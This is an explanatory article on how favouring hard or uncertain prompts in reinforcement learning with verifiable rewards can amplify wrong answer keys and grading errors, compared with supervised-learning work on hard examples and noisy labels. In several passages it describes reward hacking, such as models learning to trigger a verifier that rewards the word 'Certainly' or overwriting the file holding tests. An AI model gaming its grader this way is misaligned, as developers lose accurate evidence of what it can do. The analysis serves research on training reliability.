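# How favouring hard prompts in reinforcement learning can amplify labelling and grading errors

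## Training on graded attempts, and the worry about hard prompts

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. They use it heavily for mathematics, programming and other work that a program can check against an answer key or tests. Many training methods give extra weight to prompts that the model solves rarely, or only some of the time, since more practice on a prompt it always solves changes little. But answer keys and tests contain mistakes, and a prompt with a wrong key can look just like a difficult one. Favouring hard prompts may therefore give extra weight to errors, and a model trained on those errors may learn ways of scoring well that have nothing to do with the task.

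### One training step

The name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models after pretraining. Reinforcement learning on language models had usually relied on a reward model, a second neural network that estimates how much people would like a response. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gave ten points to a response it could confirm as correct and zero to an incorrect one. A verifier is anything that assigns rewards in this way, such as an answer checker, a test suite or another language model acting as judge.

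Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe the reasoning model that made the approach popular. For mathematics, their verifier read the final answer from a marked box and checked it by rule. For programming contests, it compiled the model's program and ran it on preset test cases. They used fixed rules for reasoning tasks because these seemed more reliable than learned reward models, which they had found prone to reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task) in large runs.

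These runs involve millions of responses. Guo and colleagues trained their first model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps with 512 responses per step, a little over five million in total. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cites more than 100 million responses in four weeks for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. People read only a small fraction of these responses, so the verifier's grades stand even when they are wrong.

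*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies faulty verifiers using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637. The model sees only the sum, while the verifier also has the reference answer. Here, "prompt" means the whole training task, including the hidden answer or tests. The model samples, say, eight complete responses, called attempts here and rollouts in papers, which together form a group. The verifier extracts the final number from each attempt, compares it with 79.637 and assigns a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose three attempts are right and five are wrong.

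Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that Guo and colleagues used, then compares each attempt with its own group. It gives every attempt a signed number, the advantage:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here the mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each incorrect one about −0.77. The update raises the probability of the words in an attempt if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt receives the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so a clumsy line in a correct attempt is reinforced along with the rest. GRPO also limits how far a single update can push any probability, and it usually adds a penalty for drifting from a reference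 copy of the model.

Older methods trained a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and measured each attempt against that prediction. GRPO avoids training this network by using the group's mean reward instead, so each attempt's advantage depends on the rewards given to the others. If the verifier wrongly rewards one of the five incorrect attempts, the group has four rewards in eight, and every advantage becomes +1 or −1. The wrongly rewarded attempt moves from −0.77 to +1, the three correct attempts receive less reinforcement, and the four remaining failures receive a heavier penalty.

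Because each reward is compared with the group's mean, a group teaches the model nothing when all its attempts earn the same reward. If all eight attempts are right, the mean is 1 and each reward minus the mean is zero. If all eight are wrong, the mean is 0 and the differences are again zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so programmers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. Every advantage is then zero and the prompt does not change the model, which is why *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards such groups. Changing the size of the reward does not help. DAPO uses rewards of +1 and −1 where others use 1 and 0, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference.

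### Hard prompts and uncertain prompts

A prompt's pass rate is the share of its attempts that the verifier rewards, which is 0.375 in the example. A prompt is hard if its pass rate is low, and uncertain if its attempts have mixed results, with a pass rate near one half. Both labels depend on the model as well as the prompt. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) points out that a problem can move between easy, medium and hard during training because the model changes.

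A pass rate is also only an estimate of the true probability p that the model solves a prompt, and nobody observes p directly. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) defines a prompt as hard if p is at or below a threshold of 0.1. A prompt with p of exactly 0.1 has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of producing no correct attempt in a group of eight, and will then look impossible. Another group of eight might include two correct attempts, making the same prompt look moderately difficult.

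Chakma and colleagues list recent methods that use such estimates to replay, filter out or reweight prompts. Prioritization here means any rule that samples, keeps or weights some prompts more than others because of their pass rate or disagreement. It matters which prompts a rule favours. When rewards are 1 or 0, the variance within a group is the pass rate times one minus the pass rate, which peaks at a pass rate of one half and shrinks as the pass rate nears 0 or 1. *VCRL* (2025) uses that variance to choose prompts, so it favours uncertain prompts over both the hardest and the easiest. A rule that weights prompts by how often the model fails gives the most weight to the hardest ones, though people describe both approaches as focusing on difficulty.

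The risk also differs, because on a hard prompt the rare reward may be the mistake. Suppose someone has mistyped the reference answer to the sum above as 79.673. Seven attempts reach the true answer and score 0. The eighth makes an error that happens to give 79.673, and scores 1. The prompt now looks hard, with a pass rate of one in eight, and the update reinforces only the wrong attempt. GRPO gives that reward more weight because it divides by a small standard deviation.

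Now suppose the answer key is correct, but four attempts write the answer as 79.637 and four as 79637/1000, and the checker accepts only decimals. All eight are right, yet the pass rate is one half, which makes the prompt look as uncertain as possible. The update steadily pushes the model towards writing decimals. That may be harmless, or even useful if users want decimals, but it doesn't teach arithmetic. Uncertain prompts produce plenty of rewards, but those rewards may separate the attempts by something irrelevant.

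### How a grade can be wrong

A false positive is a reward for an incorrect attempt. A false negative is a reward withheld from a correct one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, write their rates as conditional probabilities:

ρ+ = P(reward = 1 | attempt incorrect)

ρ− = P(reward = 0 | attempt correct)

If the model solves a prompt with true probability p, the expected pass rate is p(1 − ρ−) + (1 − p)ρ+. This equals p only when the two kinds of error are absent or happen to cancel. The same verifier can be reliable on some prompts and close to useless on others. Take a verifier with no false negatives and a ρ+ of 5%. On a prompt that the model solves half the time, about 5% of the rewards go to incorrect attempts. On a prompt that it solves 2% of the time, about 71% do, because far more of the attempts are incorrect. Real error rates vary from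 prompt to prompt, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it shows why a modest average error rate is little evidence that rewards on hard prompts are accurate.

The designer has to decide what counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi note that if the designer wants sound reasoning as well as a right answer, a right answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive. Most RLVR work checks only the final answer, or whether a program behaves properly.

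A flawed prompt can have one of three faults, and each calls for a different repair.

The task may be ambiguous. A request to list a shop's top customers could mean the biggest spenders or the most frequent buyers, but a reference answer can match only one reading. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trace many errors in a dataset of database questions to ambiguity in ordinary language. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, describe a software task whose hidden test depends on a private method and a private flag that don't appear in the bug report, so a programmer could fix the bug properly and still fail. They treat this as a gap in the task statement, and they usually repair such gaps by adding the missing requirement to the statement and leaving the test unchanged.

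The reference answer may be wrong, or it may be incomplete, as when a mathematics problem has several valid answers and the reference lists only one. A wrong reference answer causes both kinds of error. Every correct attempt scores 0, so ρ− for that prompt is 1, and any attempt that gives the same wrong answer scores 1.

The verdict can also be wrong when the task and the key are both sound. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". A test suite may miss errors. Zhang and colleagues show a patch to pandas, a Python library for data analysis, that ignores one of a function's options and still passes every original test. Gupta and Joshi also include cases in which the model can alter the verifier or its environment, for instance by overwriting the file that holds the tests. Zhu and Kang think that ordinary engineering can often fix verifier errors and that wrong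 annotations are the harder problem. That is more plausible for a checker that mishandles fractions than for a test suite that has to cover every way a program can be wrong.

Each of these faults can be random or systematic. Egashira and colleagues define a random error as one whose probability depends only on whether the attempt is correct, and not on anything else about the prompt or the attempt. Experimenters imitate random errors by flipping rewards with a fixed probability. The model's behaviour doesn't affect the flips, so the error rates ρ+ and ρ− stay constant throughout training. A systematic error depends on what the prompt and the attempt contain. For example, Egashira and colleagues built verifiers that reward any response containing the word "Certainly", and others that reject correct answers in a particular mathematical format. A model can learn to produce the word or avoid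 the format, so the error rates change during training, and rates measured at the start may be badly out of date by the end.

An exploitable error is a false positive that a model can learn to trigger, on purpose or by habit. Gupta and Joshi add that the model must already produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Some systematic errors can't be exploited on other prompts. The mistyped 79.673 is systematic because it rewards the same wrong number every time. But memorising that number doesn't help a model with other sums, whereas "Certainly" would earn a reward on all of them.

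To observe exploitation, Egashira and colleagues track both the average reward the verifier gives and the average reward a perfect verifier would have given. When a model is hacking its reward, the first can rise while the second stalls or falls. They could compute both because they chose arithmetic, but most developers have only the first.

### The worry, in three claims

The basic problem, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that a developer can learn from a pass rate "whether a task yields reward, not whether that reward is right". The worry that prioritizing hard prompts makes this problem worse combines three claims.

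1. Flawed prompts are overrepresented among hard or uncertain prompts.
2. The update magnifies the wrong rewards that these prompts produce.
3. The model therefore learns to hack its reward sooner.

Each can fail while the others hold.

Flawed prompts are plausibly overrepresented among hard ones, and some developers already try to remove them. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral AI, describes discarding problems on which most attempts agree on an answer that differs from the key, because the key is then more likely to be wrong. But flaws can also make a prompt look easy. Tests that check too little raise the pass rate, as does a wrong key that matches a mistake the model often makes. A rule that favours low pass rates would select such prompts less often.

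A flawed prompt also doesn't have to produce a large update. If a test rejects every reasonable solution, all eight attempts score 0 and every advantage is zero, so the attempts waste computing time but the model learns nothing false from them. Many of the hardest prompts in a dataset could therefore be flawed and still have almost no effect on what the model learns. Their effect depends on how often attempts at the same flawed prompt get different rewards, and on how the training method uses those differences.

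Wrong rewards teach a model to hack only if they reinforce behaviour it can reuse on other prompts. A thousand answer keys with unrelated errors might slow learning or lower accuracy without teaching the model any such behaviour. Favouring hard prompts could also bring hacking forward when the task statements and answer keys are all sound. Honest attempts at very hard prompts seldom earn reward, so a shortcut past the verifier can earn most of it. Early hacking in a run that favours hard prompts is therefore weak evidence that mislabelled prompts caused it, unless hacking starts later in a matching run on corrected prompts.

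## What supervised learning found about hard examples and wrong labels

Researchers encountered this problem in supervised learning long before anyone trained a language model on verified rewards. In supervised learning, each training example has a label, such as the name of the object in a photograph, and the model learns to give that label. The loss measures how far the model's output is from the label, so an example with a high loss is hard in much the same sense as a prompt with a low pass rate. Since the 1990s, researchers have designed many methods that concentrate on hard examples, and have repeatedly found wrong labels among those examples.

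### AdaBoost and the mislabelled example

Boosting builds an accurate classifier out of many weak ones. AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in the mid-1990s, trains the weak classifiers one after another and gives every example a weight. After each round it raises the weight of the examples that the latest classifier got wrong. If ε is the share of the total weight on those examples, then:

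weight of a misclassified example → weight × e^α

weight of a correctly classified example → weight × e^(−α)

where α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε)

AdaBoost then rescales the weights to sum to 1, which always leaves the misclassified examples with exactly half of the total.

Suppose ten examples start with a weight of 0.1 each, and one is mislabelled. The first three weak classifiers all give that example its true class, which counts as an error. The first classifier also misses two other examples, so the weighted error ε is 0.3 and the mislabelled example's weight rises to 0.17. The second classifier gets those two right but misses one new example, and the mislabelled example's weight rises to 0.35. The third also misses one new example, and the weight reaches 0.44. A correctly labelled hard example loses weight as soon as a classifier gets it right, whereas the mislabelled one loses weight only when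 a classifier predicts the wrong class. By the fourth round, any classifier that gives the mislabelled example its true class has a weighted error of at least 44%, barely better than guessing, so the search for a low-error classifier now favours one that reproduces the bad label.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, Dietterich (1999) measured the harm from wrong labels on nine datasets. He changed up to 20% of the labels at random and compared AdaBoost with a single decision tree and with bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample of the data, regardless of difficulty.

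| Labels changed | AdaBoost against a single tree | AdaBoost against bagging |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 wins, 0 losses, 3 ties | 5 wins, 0 losses, 4 ties |
| 5% | 3 wins, 3 losses, 3 ties | 1 win, 5 losses, 3 ties |
| 10% | 2 wins, 3 losses, 4 ties | 1 win, 6 losses, 2 ties |
| 20% | 3 wins, 6 losses, 0 ties | 0 wins, 6 losses, 3 ties |

AdaBoost went from the best method to the worst as the share of wrong labels grew, and with 5% of the labels wrong it had already lost its lead over bagging. On one dataset, Dietterich also tracked the weights after corrupting 560 of 2,800 labels. The corrupted fifth soon held half of the total weight, so a corrupted example had on average four times the weight of a clean one. Bagging held up well. Dietterich suggested, but did not test, that this was because each resample leaves out about 37% of the examples, so many trees are trained without any given wrong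 label.

### A theorem about convex boosters

Many researchers blamed AdaBoost's exponential weights for its sensitivity to wrong labels and designed boosters with gentler ones. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that gentler weights are not enough for boosters that minimise the sum of φ(yF(x)) over the training examples. Here y is the label, +1 or −1, F(x) is the weighted vote of the base classifiers, and φ is a potential function that is larger the further the vote falls on the wrong side. AdaBoost uses φ(z) = e^(−z). The theorem applies to any φ that is convex and nonincreasing, has a continuous derivative that is negative at zero, and approaches zero as z grows.

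Under those conditions, for any noise rate η between 0 and ½, there is a dataset that some weighted vote labels perfectly, but on which the booster misclassifies half of the examples if each training label flips with probability η. Stopping early does not help. If the designer fixes a limit on the total size of the voting weights before seeing the data, the error can still be arbitrarily close to half.

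The dataset needs only four examples with two features each, all labelled positive. One is at (1, 0), one at (γ, 5γ) and two at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small positive number. A vote that uses only the first feature classifies all four correctly. With 10% label noise and γ = 0.05, however, AdaBoost's potential is minimised by a weight of about 1.27 on the first feature and about 2.01 on the second. The first weight stays small because some copies of (1, 0) have flipped labels, and a large weight would greatly increase the potential on those copies. The second weight has no effect at (1, 0), and raising it to about 2.01 lowers the potential at (γ, 5γ) by more than it increases the potential at the two copies of (γ, −γ). Both of those copies are then misclassified, because the second weight is larger than the first.

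With γ = 0.1, the same booster labels all four correctly. The theorem shows that a bad dataset exists for every noise rate, but not how often real datasets are bad. Long and Servedio also built 100 larger datasets on the same pattern, with 10% noise and yes-or-no features. AdaBoost averaged 33% training error on them, and two boosters with gentler potentials averaged 30% and 27%.

Later papers often overstated the result. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects their summaries, one of which calls any method based on a convex loss inherently ill-suited to random label noise. *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2023) instead attributes the failure to the restriction to linear separators, which combine the base classifiers in a single weighted sum. Long and Servedio had already pointed to boosters that route examples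 through a branching program and tolerate the same noise. Their theorem also doesn't cover boosters with non-convex potentials, such as Freund's BrownBoost, and *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments that support BrownBoost. Favouring hard examples is less dangerous when an example's influence eventually stops growing, as it does in BrownBoost, which in effect gives up on examples that stay badly misclassified for too long.

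### Training on the highest losses, or the lowest

Deep learning researchers returned to hard examples because of problems like object detection, where a program must classify thousands of candidate regions in a photograph. Nearly all of them are plain background, and the total loss from these easy regions can outweigh the loss from the rest. In 2016, Abhinav Shrivastava and colleagues introduced online hard example mining, which computes the loss on the candidates and updates the model only on those with the highest loss. Focal loss, which Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps every candidate but gives easy ones less weight by multiplying each loss by a factor, usually (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives to the label.

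Suppose a model assigns p = 0.9 to the label of an easy example, but only p = 0.01 to the label of a mislabelled one because it confidently predicts the true class. Under the ordinary loss, −ln p, the mislabelled example counts about 44 times as much as the easy one. Focal loss raises the ratio to about 4,300. It can still be worth using in object detection, because easy background regions are so numerous and most labels are right.

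Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, tested what happens when the labels are less reliable. At each step they drew a large random batch and trained only on the tenth of it with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this rule reached 90% accuracy, against 87% for random selection. When they randomised 10% of the labels and changed nothing else, the rule reached only 28%, against 85% for random selection. With the same noise on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the rule reached 4% and random selection 50%. This was a harsh test because, when a tenth of the labels are corrupt, a rule that keeps a tenth of each batch can select almost entirely corrupted examples.

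One rule in the same comparison sampled hard examples, those with large gradients, more often but scaled down their updates to cancel the extra emphasis. The extra sampling did little harm, and the rule ended at 84% accuracy on the noisy CIFAR-10.

Other researchers favoured low-loss examples instead. Self-paced learning, from 2010, starts with examples whose loss is below a threshold and raises the threshold as training goes on. Co-teaching, from 2018, trains two networks at once. Each network selects the lowest-loss examples in a batch for the other to train on, so that its errors about which labels are clean do not feed directly back into its own training.

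This small-loss rule depends on networks usually fitting clean labels before wrong ones. Clean labels follow shared patterns, whereas a network has to memorise random wrong labels one by one. A large network can eventually fit even pure noise, so a high loss is a fairly good sign of a wrong label only for part of training. Magistral's rule of discarding problems where most attempts agree on an answer that differs from the key relies on a similar signal.

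The small-loss rule also discards correctly labelled examples that are difficult, and it gives little protection against systematic errors. If annotators label every wolf in the snow as a husky, the wrong labels also follow a pattern, which a network can learn as early as any other. As a compromise, *Which Samples Should be Learned First* (2021) suggests favouring easy examples at the start and hard ones later, when easy examples dominate the training set. It makes an exception for data with heavy noise.

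### What a difficulty score picks up

A single loss value cannot show whether an example is hard or mislabelled, but a record of how the model's predictions change over training gives more information. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) recorded the probability that a language model gave to each example's label after every pass through the data. They called the mean of these probabilities confidence and their standard deviation variability. Examples with low confidence and low variability, which the model gets wrong throughout training, are "hard to learn". Examples with high variability, which resemble uncertain prompts, are "ambiguous". This term describes only the model's changing predictions, and a person may find the examples clear.

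Wrong labels were mostly in the hard-to-learn region. When Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of commonsense puzzles, confidence on the flipped examples fell to low levels, and variability rose for some of them. A simple classifier using only confidence separated flipped from clean examples perfectly on a balanced test set, but did much worse using only variability. They then ran the confidence classifier on the original data and relabelled a sample by hand, without seeing the existing labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the examples flagged by the classifier were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 13% of those it classified as clean. In SNLI, a larger set of sentence pairs, the figures were 76% and 4%.

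Yet training on difficult examples improved accuracy. With only the third of WinoGrande that had the highest variability, the model scored 87.6% on a related outside test, against 86.0% for the full dataset and 85.6% for a random third. Even the hard-to-learn third reached 87.2%. The classifier had flagged only 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande examples, so most of that third was presumably sound, and removing the flagged examples made little difference to accuracy. Where labels are this clean, avoiding hard examples would reduce accuracy more than the errors do. However, when Swayamdipta and colleagues cut the training set to the most ambiguous 17%, the model learned nothing until they replaced a tenth of those examples with easy ones.

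*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) introduced EL2N, a score calculated for each example early in training. The score is the length of the difference between the model's predicted probabilities and the label, written as 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. To shrink a training set, one can keep the high-scoring examples and prune the rest. An example scores about 0.71 when the model is split evenly between the labelled class and one other, and close to the maximum of 1.41 when the model is sure of a different class. A mislabelled example therefore scores near the maximum if the model is confident of the correct class. In the paper's noise experiment, images with corrupted labels tended to score higher than the rest, and an image's score tended to rise once its label was corrupted. Pruning this way would keep a disproportionate share of the wrong labels, though a person could also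 use the high scores to find them.

Hard examples can also waste effort when their labels are right. In active learning, the model chooses which unlabelled examples people should label next, usually those on which it is least certain. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight such methods on questions about images, using five models and four datasets, and none reliably beat choosing at random. In one of the largest datasets, 25–30% of the examples fell in the region of low confidence and low variability, and labelling errors were too rare to explain this. These examples required reading text in the image, knowing facts from outside it, or answering questions with several valid answers, such as what is on a shelf that holds many things. The methods picked these examples first and moved to easier ones only when the hard ones ran short. After Karamcheti and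 colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly such examples, the methods needed a third to a half as many labels as random choice.

A newer experiment indicates that an example's value can also depend on when the model trains on it. *Learning What Matters* (2025) selects training data for a model of images and text by relative error. At one stage the method emphasised counting, but this brought no improvement, probably because the model wasn't yet ready to learn it. Gains were also small on difficult tasks such as reading charts, a skill that appeared in only about 1% of the training data. Correcting labels would not have helped in either case.

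### Optimising for the worst cases

Some researchers favour high-loss examples to make models fairer. A classifier can do well on average but badly for a small group of people, and developers often don't know who belongs to which group. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) addresses this by minimising the loss on the part of the training data where it is highest. One common version, conditional value-at-risk, trains the model on the fraction α of examples with the highest loss, where α is meant to match the smallest group's share of the data.

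That fraction also contains the outliers. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) showed this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Ordinary training beat DRO even for the worst-off group, and DRO's accuracy fluctuated during training. When Zhai and colleagues removed the 1,000 examples, out of about 5,000, that an ordinary model fitted worst, DRO became stable and accurate. This alone is weak evidence that outliers were the cause, because the removed examples must have included some honest hard ones. Zhai and colleagues then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, which barely affected ordinary training but badly hurt DRO.

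Their remedy, DORO, first discards a small fraction of each batch with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, accuracy for the worst-off group was 54% with ordinary training, 66% with conditional value-at-risk (a form of DRO) and 72% with the DORO version. So DRO helped even with the outliers included, and trimming improved it. As Zhai and colleagues discarded more of each batch, worst-group accuracy first rose and then fell. They also used group labels to choose among the trained models, which a developer who doesn't know the groups could not do.

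Trimming by loss is less well founded than those results suggest. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) notes that DORO's algorithm is not guaranteed to converge, and shows that its filter can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data. The examples with the highest loss under the current model may not be the bad ones.

### Subtracting the loss that held-out data cannot remove

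Mindermann and colleagues tried to replace that guess with a comparison. Their method, reducible holdout loss selection or RHO-LOSS, looks for the training example that would most improve the model's predictions on held-out data, which the model does not otherwise train on. Testing this directly would mean training on every candidate in turn. Bayes' rule gives a shortcut. How much an example would improve predictions of the held-out labels equals how much the held-out data would improve the prediction of that example's own label. The second quantity is easier to estimate:

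score = loss under the current model − loss under a model trained on held-out data

Suppose the current model has a loss of 4.0 on a mislabelled example and 2.0 on a hard but correctly labelled one. A rule that picks the example with the highest loss would choose the mislabelled one. RHO-LOSS instead scores each example by subtracting the held-out model's loss from the current model's. Training on other data doesn't help a model predict a random wrong label, so the held-out model might have a loss of 3.9 on the mislabelled example, for a score of 0.1. Its loss on the correctly labelled example might be 0.6, for a score of 1.4, so RHO-LOSS picks that example. Examples the current model has already learned also score low, because its loss on them is already low.

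The exact formula requires a second model trained on both the held-out data and everything the first has seen so far. Mindermann and colleagues replaced it with a small model trained once, on the held-out data alone. The resulting ranking correlated only moderately (0.51) with that of their most exact version. RHO-LOSS still reached 91% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 data with 10% noise, six points above random selection, whereas training on the highest losses had ended at 28%. On Clothing-1M, a million photographs with labels scraped from the web, it reached 72%, compared with 70% for random selection, which it matched in 18 times fewer steps on average. The small model itself was right only 62% of the time on that dataset.

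However, RHO-LOSS separates predictable labels from unpredictable ones. The held-out examples normally come from the same source as the training set. If that source mislabels wolves in the snow as huskies, a model trained on the held-out examples learns to do the same, its loss on those labels is low, and the mistake looks worth learning. The method can also pass over rare but valid examples, because the held-out data may not cover them. Mindermann and colleagues warn that the selection might neglect minority groups, and suggest an unbiased held-out set as a possible remedy. A held-out set with cleaner labels would also help with systematic label errors.

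### From labels to rewards

Much of this carries over to reinforcement learning. A pass rate, like a loss, cannot show whether the model or the grader is wrong. Comparing the model with a second source of evidence can help, but it won't reveal systematic errors that the source shares with the grader. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) scores reinforcement-learning tasks partly by whether their reward improves during training, though reward can also improve because the model is exploiting a grading error.

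However, a supervised model moves towards every wrong label it trains on, even if it would never have given that answer, whereas in reinforcement learning a wrong answer key can reinforce an answer only after the model has produced it.

Suppose a model chooses from a fixed list of answers, a wrong one is marked correct in the answer key, and the model gives that answer with probability q. Supervised training raises the answer's score inside the model in proportion to 1 − q. Reinforcement learning with a plain reward of 1 or 0 raises it, on average, in proportion to q(1 − q). If q is 0.001, the supervised increase is about a thousand times larger. GRPO's scaling changes that ratio, but the model still has to sample the wrong answer to be rewarded for it, and fewer than 1% of groups of eight samples would contain it.

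In boosting and hard example mining, the most damaging labels were those to which the model gave the lowest probability. This lesson does not carry over to reinforcement learning, where such wrong answer keys mostly produce groups with no reward, from which the model learns nothing. A wrong key can reinforce a wrong answer only if the model's own mistakes sometimes match it, so the harm depends on where wrong keys fall in the range of pass rates. False negatives, which are correct attempts marked wrong, also have a different effect. A wrong label pushes a supervised model away from the true answer every time it trains on the example, whereas GRPO penalises a false negative only if another attempt in its group earns a reward.

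The protection weakens once a wrong answer begins to earn rewards. In supervised learning, the push towards a wrong label, 1 − q, shrinks as q, the model's probability of giving that label, rises. Under a plain reward, the average push is q(1 − q), which grows until the model gives the wrong answer half the time, because each rewarded wrong answer makes the next one more likely.

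## How training methods favour hard and uncertain prompts

The product q(1 − q), which makes a rewarded mistake spread, also describes how much a model can learn from a sound prompt. This is the main argument for giving some prompts more weight than others, and it is a strong one, because generating attempts takes a lot of compute and the model learns nothing from many of them. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on a random tenth of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Only 19% of the training steps had a group with mixed rewards, and fewer than 4% did when the model was trained on the easiest tenth. In the other steps, the model generated a full group of solutions and learned nothing from them.

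### Why variance measures what a prompt can teach

Let p be the chance that the verifier rewards an attempt, rightly or wrongly. The reward r is then 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is p. Squaring changes neither 0 nor 1, so the mean of r² is also p, and

variance = mean of r² − (mean of r)² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

If a model solves a prompt with probability p, the variance of its pass/fail reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 1/2, 0.09 at p = 0.1 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01. Two attempts at the same prompt receive different rewards with probability 2p(1 − p), and GRPO learns only from such differences.

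Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, turn this into a limit on what one update can achieve. For a small step, the expected reward rises by about the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. The gradient is an average over attempts of (r − p) times the direction that makes the attempt more likely. If r rarely differs much from p, that average has to be short, which gives

improvement from one step ≤ learning rate × S × p(1 − p)

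where S is the average squared length of those directions. This is an upper limit, so a prompt with low variance cannot help much, but a prompt with high variance may not help either. It also applies only to algorithms that subtract the mean reward and stop there. GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the dependence on p(1 − p), as Foster and colleagues point out, though they add that several attempts to reproduce R1-Zero worked better without the division.

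Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, offer a lower limit. They start from a common training objective, the expected reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the initial model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The model that maximises this objective has a known form: take the initial model, multiply the probability of every rewarded attempt by e^(1/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. The left side below is the KL divergence between the initial model and that optimum:

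ln(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β ≥ p(1 − p)/(2β²)

Bae and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on expected policy improvement. The bound is highest at p = 1/2. Both sides of the inequality are zero when p is 0 or 1, because scaling the probability of every attempt equally, or of none, leaves the policy unchanged.

The left side measures how much the model still has to change, not how much an update will change it. The inequality is an approximation that works best when β is large. With β = 1 and p = 1/2, it narrowly fails, because the left side is 0.120 and the right side is 0.125. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, the left side is 4.3 at p = 1/2 but 6.7 at p = 0.1, so the model has more to learn on the harder prompt. Variance is therefore a better guide to how much a few attempts can reveal than to how much the model has left to learn. There can be reasons to favour hard prompts as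 well as uncertain ones.

### Discarding uniform groups

DAPO's dynamic sampling is the mildest of these methods. It discards groups with uniform rewards and draws new prompts until the batch is full of groups with mixed rewards. With eight attempts per prompt, a prompt with a success rate of p = 1/2 passes this filter 99% of the time, compared with 57% for p = 0.1 and 15% for p = 0.02. The prompts that remain are therefore mostly uncertain ones. But the discarded groups would not have changed the model anyway, so dynamic sampling only adds more of the same kind of useful prompts to each update.

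The filter alone seems to help little. When Bae and colleagues added it to GRPO, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 26.3% to 27.3% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 39.6% to 39.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model. In *VCRL*'s experiments, the full DAPO algorithm, which includes other changes, scored about a point lower than GRPO on both models tested.

Dynamic sampling is also slow, because the model has to generate the attempts that are later discarded. McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Manifold Bandits*, compared it with random sampling and with methods that learn to predict which prompts will give mixed rewards. Dynamic sampling gave the largest learning signal per update but took much longer. It also did poorly on less common kinds of problem, such as Chinese mathematics examinations. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this is because the original program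 fills the batch with whatever arrives first and skips the surplus, so rare kinds of problem can drop out. No sampling rule they tried was best on every benchmark.

### Choosing by pass rate or variance

A stricter filter keeps only prompts whose pass rate falls inside a band, such as 0.25 to 0.75. Bae and colleagues measured each prompt's pass rate over 16 attempts and continued until they had 16 prompts inside the band to train on. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on about 1,100 worked solutions and then trained it on NuminaMath, a large collection of competition problems. Narrowing the band helped up to a point. The benchmark average was 28.4% with a band of 0.1 to 0.9, 29.8% with 0.2 to 0.8, 30.1% with 0.3 to 0.7 and 29.9% with 0.4 to 0.6.

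One-sided filters did worse than no filter. Dropping only the easy prompts gave averages of 24.2% to 25.8%, and dropping only the hard ones gave 23.8% to 25.9%, compared with 26.3% for plain GRPO. Bae and colleagues conclude that training needs a balance of successes to reinforce and failures to discourage. But some of these differences are probably due to chance, because one filter removed only the prompts that the model always solved, which provide no signal about correctness, and the average still fell by two points.

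A fixed band selects harder prompts as the model improves, because the prompts that the model is uncertain about are increasingly those it used to fail. Bae and colleagues tested the initial model on the batches their filter had selected during training, and the later batches were harder for it than the earlier ones.

LILO ranks prompts instead of setting a threshold. Each training step runs as follows, where B is the number of prompts in a batch:

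```
draw 4 × B prompts at random
for each prompt:
    sample 8 attempts and grade them
    p = number of rewarded attempts / 8
    score = p × (1 − p)
keep the B prompts with the highest scores
update the model on the kept prompts
```

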